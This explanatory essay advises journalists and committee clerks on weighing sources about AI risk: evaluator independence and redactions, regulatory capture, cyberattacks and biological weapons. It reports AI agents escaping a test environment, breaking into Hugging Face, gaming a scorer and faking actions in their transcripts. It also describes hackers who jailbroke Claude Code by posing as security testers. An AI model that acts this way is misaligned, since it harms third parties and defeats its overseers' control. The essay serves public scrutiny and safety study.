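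Former employees can usually speak more freely, though many keep shares in the company and some have signed non-disparagement agreements, which are promises not to criticise it. OpenAI had departing staff sign such agreements until 2024, when it stopped after press reports. A former employee's silence is therefore poor evidence of satisfaction. A reporter can ask whether an agreement exists, even if its terms are secret. The date of departure also matters, because someone who left a year ago has probably never used the company's current models. Some former employees left to start a competitor or after a quarrel.

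Nonprofits that live on grants have no product to sell, but they need their funders' goodwill. METR is the best-documented case. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the commentator SE Gyges attacks its independence, partly by quoting METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, the units in which the companies sell the use of their models. Gyges also traces METR's grant funding. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation from which METR split off, and later a RAND Corporation programme that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects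 that Coefficient Giving meant the RAND money for METR but concedes that this is unproven.

IT之家 reported that METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees and gets its money from individuals, charities and government bodies. The chain of grants seems the weakest part of Gyges's case, since it shows that the money has a common origin but not that anyone used it to influence METR's findings. The social ties are more worrying because METR admits to them and because people seldom notice themselves going easy on friends. If these ties do soften METR's work, we would expect its reports to avoid embarrassing Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning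 threshold. That disagreement is real but mild, and it doesn't show what METR would do if it found something that could stop a product launch.

Philanthropists also pay for fellows who work in legislators' offices and newsrooms. When a funder and its fellows share a belief about AI risk, one point of view can look like several independent ones, even though sharing a belief is not corruption. The useful questions are whether the funder chose the fellow, whether it has any say over what the fellow works on, and whether the office or outlet discloses who pays.

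Academics may receive industry grants, free computing or a part-time company salary, and their students often want jobs at the same companies. Academics should be able to say whether a company had the right to review a paper before publication. It also helps if others can repeat the work. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that repeating a test may require access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). She has an interest in this, since Hugging Face's business is sharing models whose weights anyone can download, but she is right that outsiders cannot fully repeat an experiment on a model whose weights only its maker can access.

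Security vendors see attacks on their customers that nobody else sees, and they sell more when customers are frightened. A vendor that announces a wave of AI-assisted attacks should be able to say how many it counted, what made an attack count as AI-assisted, and whether the attackers could have done the same with older tools. Investors know about financing and business plans, but much of what they know about the models comes from the companies they fund. They can profit both from exaggerating what AI can do and from dismissing any risk that might lead to regulation, so the first thing to ask them is what investments they hold.

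### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that leading AI companies give outside evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), posted on October 15, announced that a six-person team from METR had started work on these terms. The team has company equipment, office space and access to internal tools roughly like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic compared the team to the examiners regulators station inside large banks.

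Comparing METR to a bank examiner makes METR look more powerful than it is, because an examiner has legal powers and the bank can't send her away. Gyges argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR's roughly 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, are too few to watch a company that employs thousands.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require METR to remove information in categories agreed in advance, but Anthropic decides what falls within them, EconoTimes reported. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) lists customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture among the categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but may not reveal the removed information.

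The first large report shows how much evidence a company can withhold when it has the right to redact. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks. They shared their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from this report, which is far more than the narrow categories it described in October. The work began in August, so it may have been done under an earlier agreement.

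A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that Anthropic would not give the committee the unredacted report because the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

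Redactions do not always matter this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that except where noted, nothing the companies removed was important to the evaluators' conclusions. Readers have to check each report for such a statement.

OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Apollo will study whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect faults such as deception. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. The terms below come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment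 Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and the statements by OpenAI and Apollo that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | Access at OpenAI | Limits on what the public will learn |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Saved versions of the model, training records and monitoring records from one run; METR sets its own priorities within that run | OpenAI picks the run |
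| Apollo | Six staff for four months, with agreed limits on access | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable; employees' statements need confirmation |
| Transluce | Six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI staff use | OpenAI may request redactions; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Tools and researchers to analyse the internals of models | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

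Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it some other way. If an engineer says that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo needs either OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence, such as logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also gives the company some control over the publication of what may be the most valuable information an embedded evaluator hears.

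Transluce's terms give OpenAI the closest thing to a veto. OpenAI cannot block the report, but it has ruled out publishing any results on models that only its own staff use. Seeing models before release is one of the main reasons to work inside a company, so the public will miss some of the findings the arrangement was meant to produce. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body outside management will read them. OpenAI also approves each staff member Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused, and takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs.

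OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. Its principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before the public hears of them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Such a delay is ordinary good practice for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. It is harder to justify when the finding concerns the company's own conduct, because the company can then announce the repair before the public learns of the fault.

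Many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sam Altman had pledged employee-level access in September, and Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators but agrees that OpenAI has not kept the pledge, and thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. The Centre for the Governance of AI recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least quarterly, in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. Pilots of six weeks and four months are well below that standard.

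A company that can redact or delay an evaluator's findings is more likely to do so when they hurt the company. Readers can therefore take criticism seriously if it is published despite those powers, whereas reassuring findings face little resistance. When an evaluator reports that risk is low and the supporting evidence is secret, readers are relying on its judgment and on its willingness to report a high risk if it found one.

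Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, thinks nobody should have to rely on that kind of judgment yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make standard safety claims for an auditor to verify. Accountants can certify a company's books in a sentence because they agree on how to check them, but evaluators have no such agreement about loss of control. As the companies say, full publication would help rivals and perhaps attackers, but the case for secrecy is stronger for training methods than for evidence of how a model misbehaves.

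### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting it. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, made the same charge after Amodei outlined principles for AI legislation in late 2026, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*. The principles include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, according to White's letter to the Commons committee.

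If the charge is right, the rules a company asks for should hurt its rivals more than the company itself. A speed limit would bind the fastest companies first, including Anthropic, but it could also protect their lead by stopping others from catching up. Until someone drafts a limit with specific numbers, this evidence fits either view.

The evidence better fits the prediction that the company should also want to choose its overseers and write their terms. Anthropic selected METR, and EconoTimes reported that Anthropic had set itself a deadline of December 15 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. Critics of capture warn about industries drafting the terms for their own examiners. But no law supplied an examiner, so Anthropic could either pick one or have none.

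A third prediction is that the company will sound more alarmed in public than in private, if its fear is a lobbying tool. But in the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, while in the private version it allowed that AI might have. The company may have had another reason to play down the number, such as reluctance to admit that it had reached a warning threshold, but a company trying to scare legislators would have published the higher figure.

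Sacks accuses Anthropic of wanting regulation for its own gain, while Gyges accuses it of offering a friendly evaluator to avoid real regulation. A good test is whether Anthropic supports government examiners with legal powers whom it cannot choose or dismiss. Support would count against Gyges's account, and opposition would count against Sacks's.

The accusers have interests too. LeCun's employer competed with the companies he named and released the weights of many of its models, a practice that strict rules could have made difficult. Sacks is an investor. Their interests do not disprove the charge, just as Amodei's do not disprove his warnings. A listener can use a person's motive to judge how far to rely on their unsupported word, but motive matters less as the evidence becomes easier to check.

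The claim that AI research is speeding up is partly checkable. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's own version of a public index that combines many benchmarks, and found scores rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. People with no stake in Anthropic can argue about which explanation is right. Anthropic's interest in the outcome deserves much more suspicion when the question is whether a speed limit is the best response, because a legislator has to choose between policies that would make different companies rich.

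### A disclosure checklist

A journalist or committee clerk can ask any source the same few questions and publish the answers that matter. The right-hand column gives the answers for METR's November report on Anthropic, based on METR's account, the coverage by Bot Mutiny and IT之家, and Gyges's criticism.

| Question | METR's report on Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Who pays the source? | Individuals, charities and government bodies; nothing from Anthropic |
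| What else does the source receive or stand to lose? | Free tokens from Anthropic; continued access, which Gyges says the company can revoke |
| What personal ties does the source have? | Some METR staff have strong social ties to AI company employees |
| What did the source see first-hand? | Internal data and about 15 interviews over 11 weeks, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff |
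| Who could cut, delay or block the findings? | Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence |
| Did the source disclose what is missing? | Yes, METR listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss |
| What can an outsider check? | The trend in benchmark scores across developers, but not the redacted evidence |

Few articles have room for the whole table, but one sentence can include most of it: "METR, a nonprofit that takes no money from Anthropic but used free access to its models, estimates that the company is improving them about twice as fast as before; Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published report."

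## Whom to ask about AI and cyberattacks

Machine learning safety researchers and information security practitioners both claim to be the people to ask about AI and cyberattacks, but they tend to ask different questions about the same event. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the safety researchers who investigated wanted to know why the agents had done it, while security practitioners wanted to know why nobody had stopped them. OpenAI published separate lessons for security and for alignment.

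### Evidence and vocabulary

A safety researcher usually studies the model. She sets it attack tasks in a test environment and counts how many it completes, or she reads its transcripts, which record its actions and often its written reasoning. An infosec practitioner usually studies a network that someone has attacked. He wants logs and indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the attacker's internet addresses or the fingerprints of malicious files. Publishing these traces lets other defenders search their own systems for them, both to check a claim and to protect themselves.

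Both kinds of evidence leave gaps. A model that does well on a hacking test may have no criminal users. Logs from a break-in may not show whether a person or an AI model entered the commands.

The two groups also mean different things by "red teaming". *Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed*, an essay by a security practitioner, describes AI safety as work on how a system tends to behave and fail, and AI security as defending the system against adversaries and misuse. The essay places red teaming under safety, where it means testing whether a model's behaviour holds up under pressure. In OpenAI's security lessons, red teaming means attacking a company's own network to see whether its protections still work. A company can therefore truthfully say it has red-teamed a model even if nobody has tried to break into the computers the model runs on, so a reporter who hears the term should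 ask whether the team tested the model's behaviour or the network's defences.

The essay also describes a security team that protects networks very well but cannot judge whether a medical triage model disadvantages some patients. Other problems need both skills. A security team can make an AI agent request access each time it needs a database, which confirms the agent's identity but doesn't stop it from misusing the data. Predicting that misuse requires someone who knows how AI agents behave.

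A safety measure can hinder security work. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the July break-in with leading commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked their requests for containing real attack commands, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The staff had to switch to a model they could run on their own machines. A researcher testing whether those filters refuse attack code would have counted the blocked requests as successes.

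Finally, the two groups worry about different attackers. Practitioners mostly deal with people who would break in anyway and will use whatever works, while many safety researchers worry more about a model that attacks without being asked to. The Hugging Face case has narrowed this gap. In *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), the security advisory firm IANS recommends that companies treat AI agents like privileged insiders and plan for agents that pursue legitimate goals in unintended ways, without malice. This behavior is close to what alignment researchers mean by misalignment, but IANS classes it as an insider threat.

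### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-known dispute between the two groups began with Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to attack roughly 30 organisations and had broken into a handful. The hackers chose the targets and approved each escalation. They got past Claude's training by posing as employees of legitimate security firms who were testing defences.

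Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. In its shorter public summary, Anthropic at first wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. The company corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second.

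Practitioners objected quickly. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise and that existing tools could already detect the techniques it described, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but said outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had sped up and which the hackers could have done with standard tools. A commentary in SC Media noted that a handful of successes among 30 targets is a rate of roughly 10 to 17 percent, which could reflect good defences or a weak method. It added that no government intelligence agency had publicly confirmed who was responsible.

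Anthropic could have answered Beaumont's first objection by publishing a list of indicators. Easterly's objection is harder to answer because it concerns uplift, which such a list can't show.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had privately shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. He also conceded that people had built the hardest part of the system, the framework that directed Claude, and that a human reviewed Claude's findings before Claude went on to the next stage. He estimated that without Claude, the campaign would have taken a team of about ten.

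If Klein's estimate is right and humans supplied 10 to 20 percent of the effort, one or two people could do the work of ten, not counting the time spent building the framework. In the formula *N* × *P* × *H*, that large saving in labour raises *N*, the number of attacks, but it doesn't show that *P*, the chance that each attack succeeds, also rose. Claude may even have lowered *P* at times, since it claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work and the hackers had to check its results.

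Beaumont was right that the techniques were familiar, and Anthropic also reported that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. But familiar attacks are still a serious problem for defenders if one person can run as many of them as ten people could before.

Klein attributed the campaign to China partly because the hackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese groups. The hackers also kept office hours and took weekends off. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese spies would use an American company's model, where they were likely to be caught, and suggested that they had wanted to be seen. Intelligence analysts who follow the Chinese state are better placed to judge whether they did than model evaluators or network defenders.

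The campaign now has an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods that security teams use to plan defences. The entry lists more than 20 techniques used in the campaign and attributes it to a "likely China nexus" group. The entry shows that a respected security organisation found Anthropic's report useful, but it is weak evidence that anyone checked the report independently, because its details follow the report closely.

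Anthropic's later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), answers some of the criticism. In it, the company said that the methods of the 2025 campaign had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. The main case concerns a suspected Russian espionage group. The report names the group's malicious programs and includes a section for indicators of compromise. It also quotes some of the malicious code and prompts, as the Associated Press noted in a story carried by WDBO.

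The Russian case also has outside support. Microsoft described the group's method of stealing data through hotel Wi-Fi in July, two months before Anthropic's report came out. Because the two companies have different customers and data but describe the same method, readers don't have to rely on either one alone.

Anthropic's report also says that criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group took more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. It describes another operation, which CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* attributes to two Chinese undergraduates. That operation produced more than a dozen of what Anthropic called "possible" zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in a month. Someone who knows the affected products would have to test these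 to confirm that they are real.

None of this shows how common AI-assisted attacks are. Anthropic sees only the use of its own models, and it says the cases it publishes are the most notable ones, not typical ones. It also analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which is closer to a count but includes only the people it caught. Firms that investigate break-ins, regardless of the tools used, are better placed to estimate what share involve AI.

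### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in on July 16, before it knew who was responsible. Working with outside forensic specialists and more than 17,000 logged events, its staff concluded that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack from start to finish. According to iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise*, one clue was that the intruder kept repeating actions that had already succeeded, probably because parallel copies had lost track of one another. The staff could not tell from the logs which model it was.

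Five days later OpenAI said that the intruders were its own agents. They had escaped from a test environment while OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models exploit software flaws. In the SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a practitioner advised readers to treat the story as marketing until someone corroborated it independently. That was reasonable advice about a preliminary account from a company that sells AI models, but Hugging Face had already provided some corroboration by describing the attack before OpenAI said its agents were responsible.

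Forensic evidence then connected the two accounts. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. Such evidence doesn't depend on a theory of why the agents acted.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) supplied evidence about why. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for one another on an improvised message board. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but roughly 1,200 of them used the board and about 700 joined the attack.

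Hugging Face's engineers, working from logs, had inferred that the agents were trying to steal the benchmark's solutions, according to a timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). METR, working from the transcripts, found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how an automated scorer would grade them. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the codes that would prove success. But they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained a code improperly, so they looked for a way to fool it.

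METR's understanding is that OpenAI never ran that check. If so, the agents could have cheated successfully without going near Hugging Face.

OpenAI's technical report, published the same day as METR's, still describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR's version seems better supported because it explains why agents that could already generate the codes kept going. The difference matters for prevention, since locking away the solutions would not have stopped agents that were trying to learn how the scorer worked.

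METR could not establish how far the intruders got. Its agreement with OpenAI did not cover the extent of the damage, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response, or how the behaviour had arisen in training. Its staff also could not run experiments on the internal research model behind about 95 percent of the agents involved, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

Another weakness is how METR read the transcripts. They were too long for three people to read, so METR delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. METR saw no specific case of Sol lying but was not confident that it would have noticed one. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code an innocent description, and Sol failed to make clear that this was deceptive.

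The attacking agents had faked actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts. METR found only small, obvious tests of this technique but could not rule out subtler tampering. Forensic investigators try to avoid this problem by working from records the intruder could not alter. A safety researcher who relies on transcripts should be able to explain how she dealt with it.

Security investigators established the extent of the damage. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days and found that the agents had reached five customer datasets, all apparently connected with cybersecurity tests. OpenAI reported that the agents had also downloaded four private code repositories. The security firm CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate its main findings. In under 13 hours, the agents had gone from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level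 control of several parts.

OpenAI's report also contains the most damaging evidence about its own response. On June 27, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and decided they did not need to stop the run. On July 5, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software server. Staff took the server offline and made some repairs, and cyber tests resumed on July 7. Jake Williams, a member of IANS's faculty of practitioners, called the failure to add enough monitoring "nothing short of negligence."

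None of these investigators examined OpenAI's response independently. METR had agreed not to, CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's lawyers, and the IANS commentators relied on OpenAI's published account. The admissions in that account are probably reliable, since they embarrass the company, but outsiders can't tell what OpenAI left out. The security writer Bruce Schneier asked why nobody was prosecuting OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Answering that requires legal as well as security expertise.

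The safety researchers' and practitioners' explanations are compatible. OpenAI found that its agents had sometimes earned rewards during training by probing and exploiting their surroundings, and that such probing became more common as training went on. Agents without that habit might never have looked for a way out, and a better-isolated network might have contained agents that did. But the two explanations lead to different remedies, so a committee that hears from only one group will probably miss some of what needs fixing.

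### Simulated networks and real ones

Some early skepticism about what AI models can do in cyberattacks is now out of date. The SANS article said the strongest models solved only about 10 to 20 percent of tasks on benchmarks such as ExploitGym. In August OpenAI reported that only 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had gone unsolved by every model it tried. Each of the other 700, or 78 percent, had been solved by at least one model.

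The two figures are not directly comparable, because OpenAI counted a task as solved if any model solved it at least once in many attempts. The 78 percent is also suspiciously high. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible by the intended method, which should leave at most 70 percent solvable that way. Either their estimate is too high or some models succeeded by another method, which OpenAI's scorer apparently did not check for. Only someone who knows both the benchmark and the software can tell which explanation is right.

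Tests on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks built for practising attacks, resemble real hacking more closely than single tasks do. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has run the best-known series. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. On December 1 the institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had compromised its most difficult network without human help in every completed run. The network was hardened, and its designers had not planted a way in. Both models did original security research to get in, so Beaumont's 2025 remark about off-the-shelf techniques no longer describes the best that AI can do.

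Practitioners still have good questions about the conditions of the December test. The models ran with their safeguards off, and a setup error gave them more initial access than the institute had intended. Nobody was defending the network, whereas staff at a real company might notice the intruder and shut it out.

An example with invented numbers shows how much defenders could matter. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps, and a model always completes them all when nobody interferes. If defenders have a 5 percent chance of catching and stopping it at each step, the attack succeeds about 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰). If their chance is 10 percent, the attack succeeds about 12 percent of the time.

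But an attacker can try more than one company. If an attack has a 36 percent chance of succeeding at each of ten similar companies, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 99 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on the hardest range was $168, so money would hardly limit the number of attempts. A practitioner can therefore be right that a well-run company would probably stop such an attack, and a safety researcher can also be right that one will probably succeed somewhere.

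The Hugging Face case gives some evidence about real defences. The company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intruders, but over a weekend they had gained broad control. Hugging Face then changed its alerts so that a serious warning would reach staff within minutes on any day. The case also shows that a range can be harder than a real target. GPT-5.6 Sol never beat the institute's hardest network, yet it played a supporting role in the break-in at Hugging Face. One case can't show how often defenders would win, and the public hears less about attacks that fail.

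### Matching the question to the person

The table below lists the people best placed to judge each part of a claim about AI and cyberattacks. It splits the "attempt" step in two because the attacker may be a person using a model or the model itself. Cryptographers are best placed to judge claims that AI has weakened encryption, like those behind the scare of November and December 2026.

| Step | Question | Whom to ask | What to ask them for |
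|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | What can the model do when nobody interferes? | ML safety researchers who run cyber tests, with penetration testers (people paid to attack systems) to build realistic targets | The conditions of the test and the number of failed runs |
| Uplift | How much more can attackers do with the model than with ordinary tools? | Penetration testers and incident responders, with a social scientist to design the comparison | Results for similar people working without the model |
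| Attempt by people | Who is using AI to attack, and how often? | Threat-intelligence analysts from more than one company, and police | How they identified AI use, and which attacks they would have missed |
| Attempt by a model | Why did an AI agent attack? | ML safety researchers who have read its transcripts | Who selected the transcripts, and whether the agent could have altered them |
| Defences | Would the attack work on a network that people are defending? | Practitioners who defend similar networks | How long they take to notice an intruder and respond, including at weekends |
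| Extent | What did the intruder reach in a real break-in? | Forensic investigators, including the victim's own | Their logs and indicators of compromise, and who hired them |
| Harm | How much damage did the attack do, or how much could it do? | Operators of the affected systems, and economists | What stopped working, for how long, and what it cost |

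## Whom to ask about AI and biological weapons

People who study biological terrorism have few attacks to learn from, unlike security practitioners, who can argue over the logs of a real break-in. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, found only 36 biological attacks among the 209,706 terrorist attacks that the Global Terrorism Database had recorded over 50 years, and at least half of the 36 killed nobody. Everyone in the argument about AI and biological weapons therefore relies on indirect evidence, usually the kind their own profession produces. AI developers and many biosecurity specialists cite tests of how well models answer biology questions. Laboratory biologists talk about how often beginners' experiments fail, and social scientists point to state weapons programmes that struggled despite money and trained staff.

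### Tests of knowledge and planning

Dario Amodei warned the US Senate about biological misuse in 2023. OpenAI later warned that models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats (quoted in Righetti 2025, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*).

The developers' best evidence is that models outscore specialists on questions about practical laboratory work. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. Virology experts wrote and reviewed its 279 questions, which cover laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Each question lists several statements, and a correct answer selects all the true ones and no others. A random guess would be right one time in 16 on a question with four statements, and less often on longer questions. *LLM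 Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts averaged 22 percent and that the leading model in 2025 outscored 94 percent of the virologists, even on questions in their own specialties. The comparison is slightly unfair to the virologists, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't ask a colleague for help, as they would at work.

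A high score on the test shows that a model knows virology. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the test as a measure of "risk-relevant virology knowledge rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability." The score it reports covers only the 107 questions without images, so it isn't comparable with scores on the full test.

Zhang and colleagues used computer-based tasks to test how much models help beginners. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered questions from several biology tests, sometimes with leading models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds, did longer coding and design tasks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners scored 5 percent without models and 28 percent with them, which is better than the experts. The researchers say that models made beginners 4.16 times more accurate across all the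 tasks, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, which is closer to three and a half times.

Beginners with models usually did worse than the models alone, so they must have ignored or spoiled some good answers. Models gave no advantage on one long virology task, where people without them scored 58 percent and people with them 53. The researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper for that task, which suggests that on other tasks much of the help was in finding and digesting the literature. They also warn that safeguards hardly slowed anyone down, because 89.6 percent of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past them. But some of those participants may have had difficulty and not mentioned it.

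Mouton and colleagues ran an exercise for RAND, an American research institute, to test whether language models help people plan a biological attack. The models were from the summer of 2023, so the result is dated. Twelve teams of three played malicious groups, such as a doomsday cult, and had seven weeks to write a plan of attack. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two language models. Four biologists and four security specialists rated each plan's feasibility on a nine-point scale. Plans from teams with a model averaged 3.30 and the others 3.52, a difference well within chance (p = 0.64), and the judges found no plan satisfactory.

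The exercise was too small to show that models didn't help, though many people took it as evidence that they didn't. Its published statistics imply a 95 percent margin of error of about one point either way, so the models could have made plans anywhere from 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. Differences between teams mattered more than the models did. An extra team, chosen for its skill at getting round safeguards, had the highest score, 5.24. The researchers attributed this mainly to careful reading of published papers, not to the model. Only four of the eight judges scored that plan, and they didn't hold the group discussion after which other plans' scores fell by more than half a point on average.

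OpenAI ran a similar test with individuals and concluded that its GPT-4 model gave "at most a mild uplift." Walsh (2024) pointed out in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that even this might overstate the result, because the test measured whether people could find information, not whether they could make anything with it.

### The tacit knowledge argument

Social scientists who study weapons programmes think such tests measure the wrong obstacle. Much of what a scientist knows is tacit, meaning she can use it but can't put it fully into words. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, illustrates this with the Soviet anthrax weapon. Its designers, at an institute in Russia, sent samples and extensive protocols to a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, but production there still took five years. The plant's staff could not fill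 the gaps in their knowledge until a team from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the site took a further three years of tests, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefence at George Mason University, says that individuals, teams and organisations each hold a different kind of tacit knowledge. Individuals pick up skills over years of practice, sometimes without noticing. Teams develop knowledge that no member has alone and lose it when they split up. Organisations have habits that help or hinder learning, and those of covert programmes tend to hinder it because secrecy keeps people apart. Written instructions supply none of this, and a beginner can't tell good instructions from flawed ones. She adds that most assessments of AI stop once someone has made the organism, which still has to be turned into a weapon.

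Kathleen Vogel of Arizona State University writes in an essay for Centrum Balticum that AI could help investigators search procurement records and satellite images for signs of a weapons programme. But she thinks AI can't evaluate the tacit side of weapons work and is poor at inferring intent. She calls the use of AI to develop bioweapons a concern that "remains distant."

Biologists describe the same problem on a smaller scale. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, reports that students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to learn to transfer small amounts of liquid properly. She also cites the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had about $1 billion and its own microbiologists but harmed nobody when it tried to spread anthrax. A reader who had worked with DNA commented that the essay slightly exaggerated the difficulty, since first-year students learn enough for most of this work. The reader added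 that Aum was freakishly incompetent and that another group might not be.

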